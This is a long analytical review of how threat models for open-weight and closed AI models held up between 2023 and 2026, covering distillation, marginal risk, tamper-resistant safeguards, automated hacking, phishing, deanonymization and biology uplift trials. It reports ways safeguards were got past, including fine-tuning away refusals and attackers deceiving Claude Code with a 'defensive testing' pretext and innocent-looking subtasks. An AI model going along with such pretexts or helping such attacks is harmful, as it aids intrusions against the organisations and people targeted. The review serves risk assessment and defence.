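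However, when the group fine-tuned the same LLaMA only on about 6,000 generated questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27, which closed more than half the gap to ChatGPT. Attackers often want only one ability from a model, so this result may be the more relevant one for a threat model.

Gudibande and colleagues noted that a stronger base model, better data or additional kinds of post-training might change their conclusion. They had used base models of at most 13 billion parameters, collected their data in simple ways, and trained the models only to copy answers.

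All of these arrived. Developers such as Meta and DeepSeek published much stronger base models and did the expensive post-training themselves, so most users no longer had to imitate another model. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model with open weights, along with six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's written-out reasoning. Training a smaller model on a stronger one's output is called distillation. The 7-billion-parameter version, the same size as Alpaca, scored 55.5 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition where OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that an update to R1 later that year brought it back near the best closed models.

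The general conclusion that fine-tuning on a stronger model's output could not bring an open model close to a closed one was out of date in less than two years, at least for mathematics. The explanation for it held up better. The small DeepSeek model started from a base that already had extensive mathematical training, and it learned from a very large set of examples in a fairly narrow field, which are roughly the conditions under which the 2023 paper expected imitation to work. A threat model that cited the paper for the claim that "imitation doesn't work" would have needed revising, but readers of one that repeated these conditions would have known what to watch for.

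### Marginal risk and the baseline it needs

By late 2023 researchers agreed that users could remove a downloaded model's refusals, but they disagreed about whether this mattered. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the disagreement to people answering different questions. A study might show that an open model gives out dangerous information but not check whether a web search does the same. The paper proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk.

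Their own worked example asks whether open models help attackers find flaws in software automatically:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from individual hackers to groups that work for governments.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had free tools for this, such as programs that bombard software with odd inputs until it crashes. They need to find only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
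3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations put several layers of protection around a system, search their own software with the same tools, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. The group knew of no case in which a malicious user had successfully automated the search with an open model. Closed models are easier to monitor, but looking for flaws is also normal security work, so their developers may struggle to pick out the criminals.
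5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Language models were already helping them test more of their code, and defenders usually have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep their better access to the best tools, that they will invest in using them, and that better models will not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

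The group concluded that the marginal risk was low. It reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, where open models had already caused clear harm and defences were weak. It also checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. It stressed that an incomplete study can still be right about what it measured, but does not by itself show that open models have increased the risk.

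Similarly, the studies of removing refusals show that an important safeguard can be removed after release, which bears on the fourth step. They don't measure how much the resulting model adds to what an attacker could already do.

The sixth step is the most useful part for a threat model. The low rating for flaw-finding depends on conditions that readers can check later. "We know of no evidence" was a statement about February 2024, and defenders can lose their better access to the best tools or fail to use it. Policy conclusions were also provisional. The NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts, it recommended that the government build up its ability to monitor the models and act as they improved.

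Stating a baseline made these arguments much clearer, but every release also changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose attackers succeed at some task 10 percent of the time with the tools of 2023, and developers publish a model if it adds no more than 3 percentage points to what is already available. If ten releases each add the permitted 3 points, none looks dangerous on its own, but attackers end up succeeding 40 percent of the time.

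OpenAI decided in 2025 to publish gpt-oss partly because it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel objected that this comparison was a "moving target." It is still the right comparison for a developer who wants to know what withholding a model would achieve, which is probably not much if an equally capable model can already be downloaded. But a hospital deciding how well to protect its records needs to know what attackers can do in total, so it needs an assessment that uses either a baseline from a fixed date or no baseline.

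### Trying to make safeguards survive a download

If trained refusals could withstand fine-tuning, developers could publish weights and still keep some control over misuse. Researchers have tried to make safeguards hard to remove through tamper-resistant training. Several groups reported that their safeguards withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples.

Other researchers then attacked the same kinds of defence with much more success. Casper and colleagues reviewed these tests and concluded that the best defences withstood several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, since a training step can use several examples, but the gap was large enough to undermine the early claims. One reason for the gap is that developers had usually trained their models against a narrow range of attacks, and safeguards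 that resist one kind of tampering can fail against another. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about this research, Casper gave an even lower range, from a few dozen steps to a couple of hundred at best.

Filtering the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats before a model's first training run, so that it never learned the subject. This relies on the same idea Gudibande and colleagues used to explain weak imitation. Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, and a little fine-tuning can undo the refusals. If the model never had the knowledge, an attacker has to teach it, which takes far more work. According to Casper, filtered models resisted tampering about ten times better than models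 with earlier post-training defences. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

Filtering has several limits, which Casper and colleagues describe:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous material that somebody hands to it. The model that knew little about biological threats could answer questions about them when it had a relevant textbook or scientific paper to read, and many models can now search the web.
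- The method seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering. It does little for narrow scientific topics, or for general tendencies such as abusive language.
- Some dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. A model that has learned nothing about attacking software may be poor at defending it, and it is still unclear whether filtering can help there.
- It may not carry over to other models. OpenAI tried a version on gpt-oss and found it ineffective, and larger models may learn the same facts from fewer surviving documents.

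Even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the threat depends mainly on whether attackers can get suitable training data, which Casper and colleagues consider an open question. A beginner might well be unable to assemble expert material on a dangerous subject. But someone with the right expertise could assemble it once, fine-tune a model on it and publish the result, as hobbyists have done with models fine-tuned not to refuse requests.

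Developers have also been slow to test for any of this. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release. The public had long been doing such fine-tuning by then, and Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals appeared after its release.

A threat model written in 2026 should therefore assume that an attacker who can run an open-weight model can also get a version that doesn't refuse requests, for free and without special skill. The attacker still needs suitable hardware, and has to rent it for the largest models. Authors can reasonably rely on filtered training data for a field like biology, provided they say how much fine-tuning the model withstood and what happened when testers gave it the missing documents.

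## 2023 to 2025: hacking, phishing and anonymity studies that depended on the best model of the day

By late 2023 anyone could download a chat model that did not refuse requests, but it was much less clear what such a model could do. Researchers who wanted to know what AI made possible usually tested the best model they could get, which meant GPT-4 or one of its successors running on the developer's servers. Their results therefore rested on the assumption, stated or not, that an attacker needs the best model. Over time, that assumption held up quite differently in research on hacking, phishing and anonymity.

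### Exploiting published software flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024) tested whether models could break into software through flaws that are public but that the software's users have not yet fixed. It used 15 such flaws, 14 from the CVE database (the standard public catalogue of software flaws) and one from an academic paper. The flaws were in websites, Python packages and software for running programs in isolation. Each model got the published description of the flaw, a browser, a terminal, web search and a simple 91-line harness. The harness ran a ReAct loop, in which the model takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action.

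GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws within five tries, and 40 percent of its runs succeeded. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, the largest of which was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, exploited none. Two widely used scanning programs also found nothing, although several of the flaws were of a kind they can't handle. Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw a third of the time but exploited only one.

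A successful attack cost $8.80 on average. The group estimated that a human expert would cost $25, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. It concluded that only GPT-4 could currently carry out these attacks, and only with the description, but said that other models needed more research. OpenAI asked the group not to publish its prompts, and the group agreed to share them only on request. Withholding the prompts could slow an unskilled attacker, but probably not someone who can write 91 lines of code.

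Fifteen flaws is a very small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, GPT-4's 13 successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 60 to 98 percent, and the other models' zero successes with a rate of up to about 20 percent. They weren't chosen at random, because the group kept only flaws in open-source software that it could reproduce. GPT-4 could also search the web, so it may sometimes have found someone else's attack code. GPT-4 was the only model to succeed out of the ten tested, but none of the ten came from Anthropic or Google.

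*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a larger test by some of the same researchers, gave a much lower figure. It used 40 flaws in web applications, all rated critical, and the best agents exploited 13 percent of them when given descriptions and five tries. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes an audit that corrected faults in the benchmark and estimated that this lowered the best result with descriptions from about 57.5 percent to about 12.5 percent.

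Open-weight models kept failing through most of 2024. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) tested teams of agents on 14 web flaws without describing the flaws to them. In each team, a planner explored the site and sent in specialists for different kinds of attack. This time the researchers made sure that the agents didn't look up the flaws. Teams running on GPT-4 exploited 42 percent of the flaws within five tries, while those running on two large open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, exploited none. Qwen 2.5 came out in September 2024, so this result dates from that autumn at the earliest. But Llama refused 31 percent of the time, and an attacker could have trained those refusals away.

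The earliest sign of open-weight models doing comparable work may be *VulnBot* (January 2025). VulnBot is a harness that splits an attack into three stages (exploring the target, scanning it for weaknesses and exploiting them) and passes a summary from each stage to the next. Llama 3.1 completed 3 of 11 real-world tasks in a hacking benchmark with the harness, and none with a plain prompt. GPT-4o completed one in other researchers' experiments, but those had different limits on the number of steps, so the results don't show that Llama was better.

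VulnBot used the same 405-billion-parameter version of Llama that had scored zero in the 2024 test of agent teams. The tasks were different, so the results don't contradict each other. Still, some of the early failures were probably due to the harness or to refusals. If so, the claim that open-weight models couldn't do this was partly wrong when researchers made it.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, May 2025) made a fairer comparison. It used 40 flaws for which organisations had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485. Given the full report of a flaw and up to three attempts, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 exploited 37.5 percent, the same share as OpenAI's o3 in the same harness. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did considerably better.

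Other tests that year were less favourable to open-weight models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), every closed model beat every open-weight one on a cyberattack evaluation, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 0.133. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025) compared models on ten relatively easy flaws that GPT-4o could reproduce. Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3 often wrote good code but failed because they had set up the target software wrongly or made a small error in the attack. An attacker who could fix such errors by hand would have succeeded more often with these models than the models did alone.

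By November 2026, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the 40 critical flaws from *CVE-Bench* in *DoGNAVY-Exploit*. Given descriptions of the flaws, the model exploited 34 on the first try in a plain ReAct loop like the one used in 2024. It exploited all 40 with a purpose-built harness that ran several lines of attack in parallel.

| Test | Tries | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
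|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, April 2024: 15 flaws, described | 5 | 87% | 0% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2024: 14 flaws, not described | 5 | 42% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, May 2025: 40 flaws, described | 3 | 67.5% | 37.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, November 2026: 40 flaws, described | 1 | not tested | 85%, or 100% with the special harness |

The last row may overstate GLM-5.2's ability. All 40 flaws became public in May and June 2024, so the model's training data could have included information about them. In the first test, 11 of the 15 flaws were newer than GPT-4's training data. Without descriptions of the flaws, GLM-5.2 exploited 20 of the 40 in the plain loop and 39 with the special harness.

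The hardware needed has also shrunk. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, ran small Qwen models on a single graphics card. The models had to read a description of a flaw and produce an input that crashed the program, which is an early step towards an attack. Even a model with 4 billion parameters solved most of the six easier tasks out of ten. A compressed 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in 19 of 30 runs, and its 14 gigabytes of weights fit on a good gaming card.

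GPT-4's other limitation in 2024 was that it could exploit flaws but rarely find them, and this lasted longer. According to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence from real software, agents first found flaws unattended, with most of their reports correct, in mid-2025. Open-weight models followed in April 2026, when Chrome's developers confirmed flaws reported by an agent running on Kimi K2.5.

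A defender who relied on the April 2024 paper could have made two reassuring assumptions. The first, that attackers need the best closed model, held for between nine and thirteen months, depending on whether one counts VulnBot. The second, that attackers need a description of the flaw, held for about fourteen months against the best systems and two years against open-weight ones.

### Phishing emails written for one person

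Spear phishing is a scam aimed at a particular person, using details about their life or work to make a message believable. Researching each target used to take a person some time, which limited how many people an attacker could go after. In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write individual messages to more than 600 British Members of Parliament, at a fraction of a cent each. The messages were cheap and plausible, but nobody sent them, so the experiment didn't show whether they would work.

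Two trials by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues then measured how often people clicked on a link in such emails. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails that people designed using a set of rules called the V-Triad. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested a tool that automated both the research on each target and the writing of the email. The tool found accurate and useful information in 88 percent of cases.

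| Trial | Control emails | AI alone | Human experts | AI with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% | 43–81% |
| 2024 | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |

In the 2023 trial, phishing emails written by GPT-4 alone drew more clicks than the control emails but far fewer than emails written by people. In the 2024 trial, AI-written emails did as well as human-written ones, and adding human help made almost no difference. But the 2024 trial had only 101 participants across four groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. The two trials are also hard to compare, because even the click rates for their control emails differed.

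Heiding's group argued that language models let attackers write convincing text in many languages at almost no cost, and increase attackers' incentives far more than they benefit defenders. Its economic analysis found a fairly large initial cost followed by a likely profit in many scenarios, especially for organisations with many targets. The group therefore had in mind an attacker who could build or buy a tool and use it on a large scale, rather than a person who wanted to trick one colleague and could write the email by hand.

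The trials used closed models, but phishing probably never depended on them as much as hacking did. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of personalised phishing, cites an attempt to write spear-phishing emails with GPT-2 in 2021. The cheap chat fine-tunes of 2023 were already fluent enough to write such emails. Researching each target is harder, because it takes an agent that can search the web and tell apart two people with the same name. Click rates for emails researched and written by an open-weight model would show how much of the 2024 result an attacker could reproduce without a closed model.

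Despite these results, phishing did not obviously surge after ChatGPT came out. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) looked for a surge. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing reports between 2022 and 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, saw attacks rise gradually until March 2023 and then fall sharply, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free internet domains. If losing free domains reduced attacks that much, writing emails was probably not what limited phishing.

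Some scammers may not want better emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the security researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers don't waste time on anyone else. His argument explains mass scams better than spear phishing, where the attacker has already chosen the victim. National totals are also a poor measure of targeted attacks, since a few well-researched emails can do great damage without changing them.

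### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Many people post under a false name and assume that nobody will take the trouble to identify them. Their implicit threat model is that a skilled investigator could work out who they are from scattered remarks about their job, town and hobbies, but would spend the hours needed only on a valuable target.

Older methods of unmasking people at scale didn't threaten this assumption much, because they needed structured data. For example, researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public IMDb profiles by comparing lists of ratings. Ordinary posts contain plenty of clues to their author's identity, but until recently a person had to read the posts to find them.

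In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that language models could do this reading. They gave models the comments of Reddit users and asked them to infer personal attributes such as location, income and sex, which don't identify a user by themselves but narrow the search. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, and it cost roughly a hundredth as much as a human reader.

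Three years later, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated the rest of the deanonymization process in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. For ethical reasons, they mostly avoided identifying people who were really anonymous. Instead, they took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent a summary of what was left. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 of the users, misidentified 25 and gave no answer for the rest.

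Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Fang and colleagues assumed that a security expert costs $50 an hour, so $4 would buy less than five minutes of the expert's work.

The group also tried the method on people who had been promised some privacy. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent tried to identify 33 of them and appeared to get 9 right, though the researchers had no way to confirm this. An earlier researcher had identified 6 scientists from the same interviews, getting around the model's safeguards by splitting the job into steps that each looked harmless, a workaround Lermen and colleagues didn't need.

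A web-searching agent is too slow and opaque for studying attacks on thousands of people, so the group also built a version that works on fixed sets of profiles:

1. A language model reads each person's posts and extracts details that might identify them, including interests and writing style.
2. Software converts the details into numerical vectors and finds the candidates whose vectors are most similar.
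3. A model compares the best candidates with the posts and chooses one.
4. A confidence score decides whether to name that person or give no answer.

When the group set the threshold so that 99 percent of the answers were right, this version matched 45.1 percent of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1 percent for a method adapted from the Netflix attack. Most of the improvement came from the third step, since the first two alone reached only 4.4 percent. Linking one person's accounts across Reddit's film communities was much harder, and the method found 2.8 percent at the same accuracy.

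People who link to their LinkedIn profile weren't trying hard to hide, so these success rates would be lower for careful users. The main tests also gave every account a true match among the candidates. A real attacker often won't know whether the right person is on the list, and if that person is missing, any name the attacker gets is wrong. Lermen and colleagues argue that the false accusation rate should carry over to real attacks better than the success rate.

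They conclude that the ordinary user's assumption no longer holds. The models they tested used the same clues as a human investigator but at a lower price, which made the attack practical. An attacker now needs a few dollars instead of scarce skill and time. This matters most to people whom nobody would have paid an investigator to find, such as someone who once complained about an employer or described an illness.

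The study used frontier models, and the researchers withheld the agent and its exact prompts. That limits who can repeat the attack today, but pseudonymous users can't rely on it for long, because old posts stay online or in other people's archives. Unlike a software company, which can fix a flaw once attackers can exploit it, someone who wrote 2,000 comments under a pseudonym in 2015 can't reliably delete every copy. Their threat model therefore has to cover every attacker who might read those comments in future.

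### Who would use the model, and how

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, of Cisco, think researchers too often treat a high score on a dangerous task as a measure of risk. Risk assessment normally involves identifying what could go wrong, estimating how often it will happen and estimating the damage. A benchmark does the first and helps with the second. To estimate how often attackers will use a capability, researchers also need to know whether it saves them money, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little skill and gets past existing defences. The damage depends on who the attackers are, whether they can do something new and whether the tool brings in people who couldn't attack before.

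Lukošiūtė and Swanda's cautionary example is research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees nothing odd but an AI system misclassifies them. The paper that started the field has more than 18,000 citations, yet after a decade they could find no documented case of criminals using the field's mathematical methods to cause harm. Attackers who wanted to fool a camera did simpler things, such as wearing a mask.

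They then worked through a case of their own, in which an attacker asks a chatbot for help with small technical problems. They wrote 100 requests based on techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour. They phrased each one as a working programmer might, with no mention of a crime. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered at least 90 percent of the requests. Claude was right on 55 percent, GPT-4 on 52 percent and Gemini on 33 percent. The same models answered only 8 to 34 percent of the blunter requests in an existing safety test.

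Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, though a capability test alone might have made it look alarming, since the models helped hackers nine times out of ten. The models sped up techniques that attackers already knew, the user had to understand enough to ask the right question, and the help did not let one person attack a thousand targets. The high compliance rate also suggests that, for requests like these, an attacker gained little by removing a model's refusals.

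They discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so researchers should measure many of them as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and have to set priorities. Both points seem right. A benchmark can give early warning of what a model can do, as long as nobody reads it as a forecast of attacks.

Unusually, they also wrote that they would be more worried if an open-weight model without safety training scored much higher on their 100 requests, because the uplift to novices might then be greater than expected. This is more useful than the GPT-3 paper's reference to "significant improvements in reliability," because it specifies a test and a type of model. But they gave no threshold score, so people could disagree about whether 70 percent counts as much higher than 55.

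Running a current open-weight model on the public test would answer the question directly, but the indirect evidence strongly suggests that the development has occurred. GLM-5.2, run in a plain loop, exploited 85 percent of a set of critical flaws. That requires getting many small technical steps right in a row, so it would be surprising if the model could answer only half of 100 questions about known techniques. Refusals would not be an obstacle either. The development may have occurred as early as 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 matched o3 on the paid-for flaws. Finding out whether novices get much more out of these models would require separate trials with novices.

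Reported misuse changed during 2025 too. Up to January, developers mostly described attackers who used chatbots to research victims, write phishing emails and debug scripts, which fits the "moderate" rating. Check Point, a security company, had also reported that a ransomware group called FunkSec was writing code with AI. Later reports described attacks in which the model did much more of the work:

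- In July, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LameHug, which asked an open-weight Qwen model for the commands to run on a victim's computer. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group of Russian military intelligence.
- In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.
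- In November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with the model doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. The group told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, and split the attack into innocent-looking tasks. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

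Within a year, the two Claude cases undermined part of the reasoning behind the "moderate" rating by showing that a few people could now attack many organisations at once. The attackers used a closed model with its safeguards in place and a harness that let it act by itself, so a defender who had waited for a better open-weight model before revising the threat model would have missed this change. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had also warned that automated attack tools would raise the risk, so a defender who read their whole paper would have been better prepared.

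Anthropic could describe the campaigns in such detail because they ran through its service, so closed models probably account for a larger share of known cases than of all misuse.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main argument has held up fairly well, even though models have improved enormously. Lbath and colleagues examined public records through October 2026. By then, the number of disclosed flaws had more than doubled in a year, but the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first known attack had not changed noticeably. The records include only attacks that somebody detected and reported, so a careful intruder would not appear in them.

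## 2023 to 2026: biology studies and the changing meaning of a novice

Researchers can test a hacking tool in minutes on a rented server, but they can't ethically test whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon. Instead, they test people on parts of the problem, such as writing a plan, answering questions about laboratory work or doing harmless laboratory tasks. They most often assume the attacker is a novice, someone who wants to do great harm but lacks the training. They usually measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it. An uplift study therefore has to make assumptions about what the attacker already knows and what they would use without the model, both of which have changed since 2023.

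### From a classroom to a laboratory

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, questioned GPT-4 and other chatbots for an hour. The chatbots named four viruses that might cause a pandemic and pointed to published methods for producing them. The paper concluded that language models would make viruses widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them as able to cause a pandemic. This conclusion went well beyond the evidence, because the class had no comparison group and the participants could also use search engines. They may have been able to learn everything they did through ordinary searches.

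RAND, an American research institute, added the missing comparison with people who had only the internet. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave teams of three up to seven weeks to plan an attack on behalf of an imaginary group, such as a doomsday cult. Four of the twelve main teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models. The participants were not really novices, because RAND wanted each main team to include someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. Experts rated the plans and judged none of them good enough to work.

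Three extra teams did have gaps in their knowledge. Two had little experience of biology or AI and got some of the lowest scores, even with a model. The third was skilled at getting around safeguards and got the highest score, although its plan skipped a review that had lowered everyone else's. It succeeded mostly by reading scientific papers. Who was on the team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

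The report limited its conclusion to planning and to the models of summer 2023. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) quoted a broader version, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group, and thought it might overstate the results. That version also omits the date, which makes it much easier to repeat after it has stopped being true.

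OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) came out the same month and separated experts from students. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course, and gave half of each group GPT-4. The experts with access used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students with access used the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals, which may be one reason they gained less.

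The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio introduced in 2025, compares AI models with experts and involves no novices. Virologists wrote its questions about practical laboratory problems. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI and their colleagues. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of them on questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluation group METR (2026).

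That summer the research organisation Active Site tested whether such knowledge would help beginners do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks the participants attempted tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Staff taught them safety but not the techniques.

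The ages in this table run from the release of the newest model tested to the publication of the result.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Models | Result | Age of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, June 2023 | 3 groups of non-scientists | none | GPT-4 and others | relevant information within an hour | 3 months |
| Mouton and colleagues, January 2024 | 12 main teams, 3 extra | internet only | two, unnamed | plans 0.22 points worse on a 9-point scale, not significant | at least 4 months |
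| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | internet only | GPT-4 | accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, not significant | 7 months |
| Virology Capabilities Test, April 2025 | virologists | the model took the test alone | o3 | model beat 94% of experts | under 1 month |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 novices | internet only | o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and, near the end, GPT-5 | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | 6 months, or 9 for those available at the start |

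### The model ages before the paper appears

Active Site's trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out almost six months later. By then Anthropic's newest public model was Claude Opus 4.6. As Zhang recounts in his work on describing attackers, Anthropic acknowledged that same month that it could not confidently rule out that this model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The trial tested beginners, who are very different attackers from a state programme, so the two findings don't conflict. But the models in the trial were already two or three releases behind the current ones when the paper came out.

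The most careful experiments tend to be the most out of date when they are published. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured how old the tested models were at publication in almost 5,800 medical studies. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, while the median preprint, a paper posted before peer review, tested one that was 3 months old. The average age across all the studies grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in the spring of 2026. Active Site's study was quick by that standard, but recruiting people, running a laboratory for weeks and analysing the results blind all take time, so the best evidence about human performance usually concerns models that many people have stopped using.

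Developers can avoid much of the delay by running a trial before they release a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a July 2026 paper, describes an unusually large trial of this kind, in which 527 teams worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. The trial compared the unreleased model with "existing public tools", which the paper took to mean internet access, a baseline that can also go out of date.

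### "Internet only" stops describing an ordinary person

The comparison group in these trials represents what attackers would do without the model. In 2023 most people would have used a search engine, so it made sense to give the comparison group only a search engine.

The "internet only" comparison was already becoming artificial when OpenAI ran its study. The company told the comparison group that it would disqualify anyone who used generative AI, including AI features in search engines. About half of the students used language models every day outside the study, so for them "internet only" meant working without a tool they normally had.

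By 2025, researchers had to work hard to keep comparison groups from using AI. Active Site blocked AI companies' websites and the AI summaries in search results, using firewalls on both the devices and the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in its internet group reported occasionally using AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues had their comparison group use a search tab that leaves out AI summaries.

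The old comparison is still useful for measuring how much AI has added since people had only search engines, but it doesn't measure how much a new model adds to the AI that people already use. Suppose that 5 percent of novices can do some task with a search engine, 20 percent with last year's free model and 24 percent with a new one. The measured gain will be 19 percentage points if the trial blocks AI in the comparison group, but only 4 if that group can use last year's model. The 4-point gain is the new model's marginal risk. Researchers can measure both gains by including both comparison groups, and should also report each group's success rate, since the gains alone don't show that 24 percent of novices succeed with the new model.

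In November 2026 the American developer Reflection AI dropped the internet-only group. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education and no more than an undergraduate degree. They had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, on paper only. Ten used Beam, the company's new open-weight model, and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6.

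Seventeen of the 20 people scored zero. One person in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. The company concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The zeros suggest that most untrained people make no progress in five hours, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift over a search engine. It was also far too small to show whether the one high scorer was lucky, talented or unusually good at using the model. For a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people, a rare success matters much more than the median result. Beam's trained refusals, which an attacker could remove, may also have lowered its users' scores.

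### Exam scores rose faster than success in the laboratory

A reassuring study's findings can still hold after newer models score much higher on tests, as has happened at least once in biology. In the spring of 2025, o3 was reported to outscore 94 percent of virologists. Someone might reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that a novice with o3 would do far better in a laboratory than one without it.

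Specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 27 percent of Active Site's AI group would finish the core tasks, against 12 percent of the internet group. The researchers had planned for a larger difference, 40.4 against 18.8 percent. In fact, 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet group finished, so the forecasts were too high for both groups and wrong about which would do better.

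The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the models. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so it had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group. More of the AI group also reached each step the researchers tracked, for 21 of the 22 steps. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. It is therefore quite likely that the models of mid-2025 gave modest help, but unlikely that they produced a fivefold improvement.

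Several factors likely explain why the test scores were such a poor guide. Experts write the test questions, using the right terms and including the relevant details. A beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong, and the models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for manual skills that people learn by watching others.

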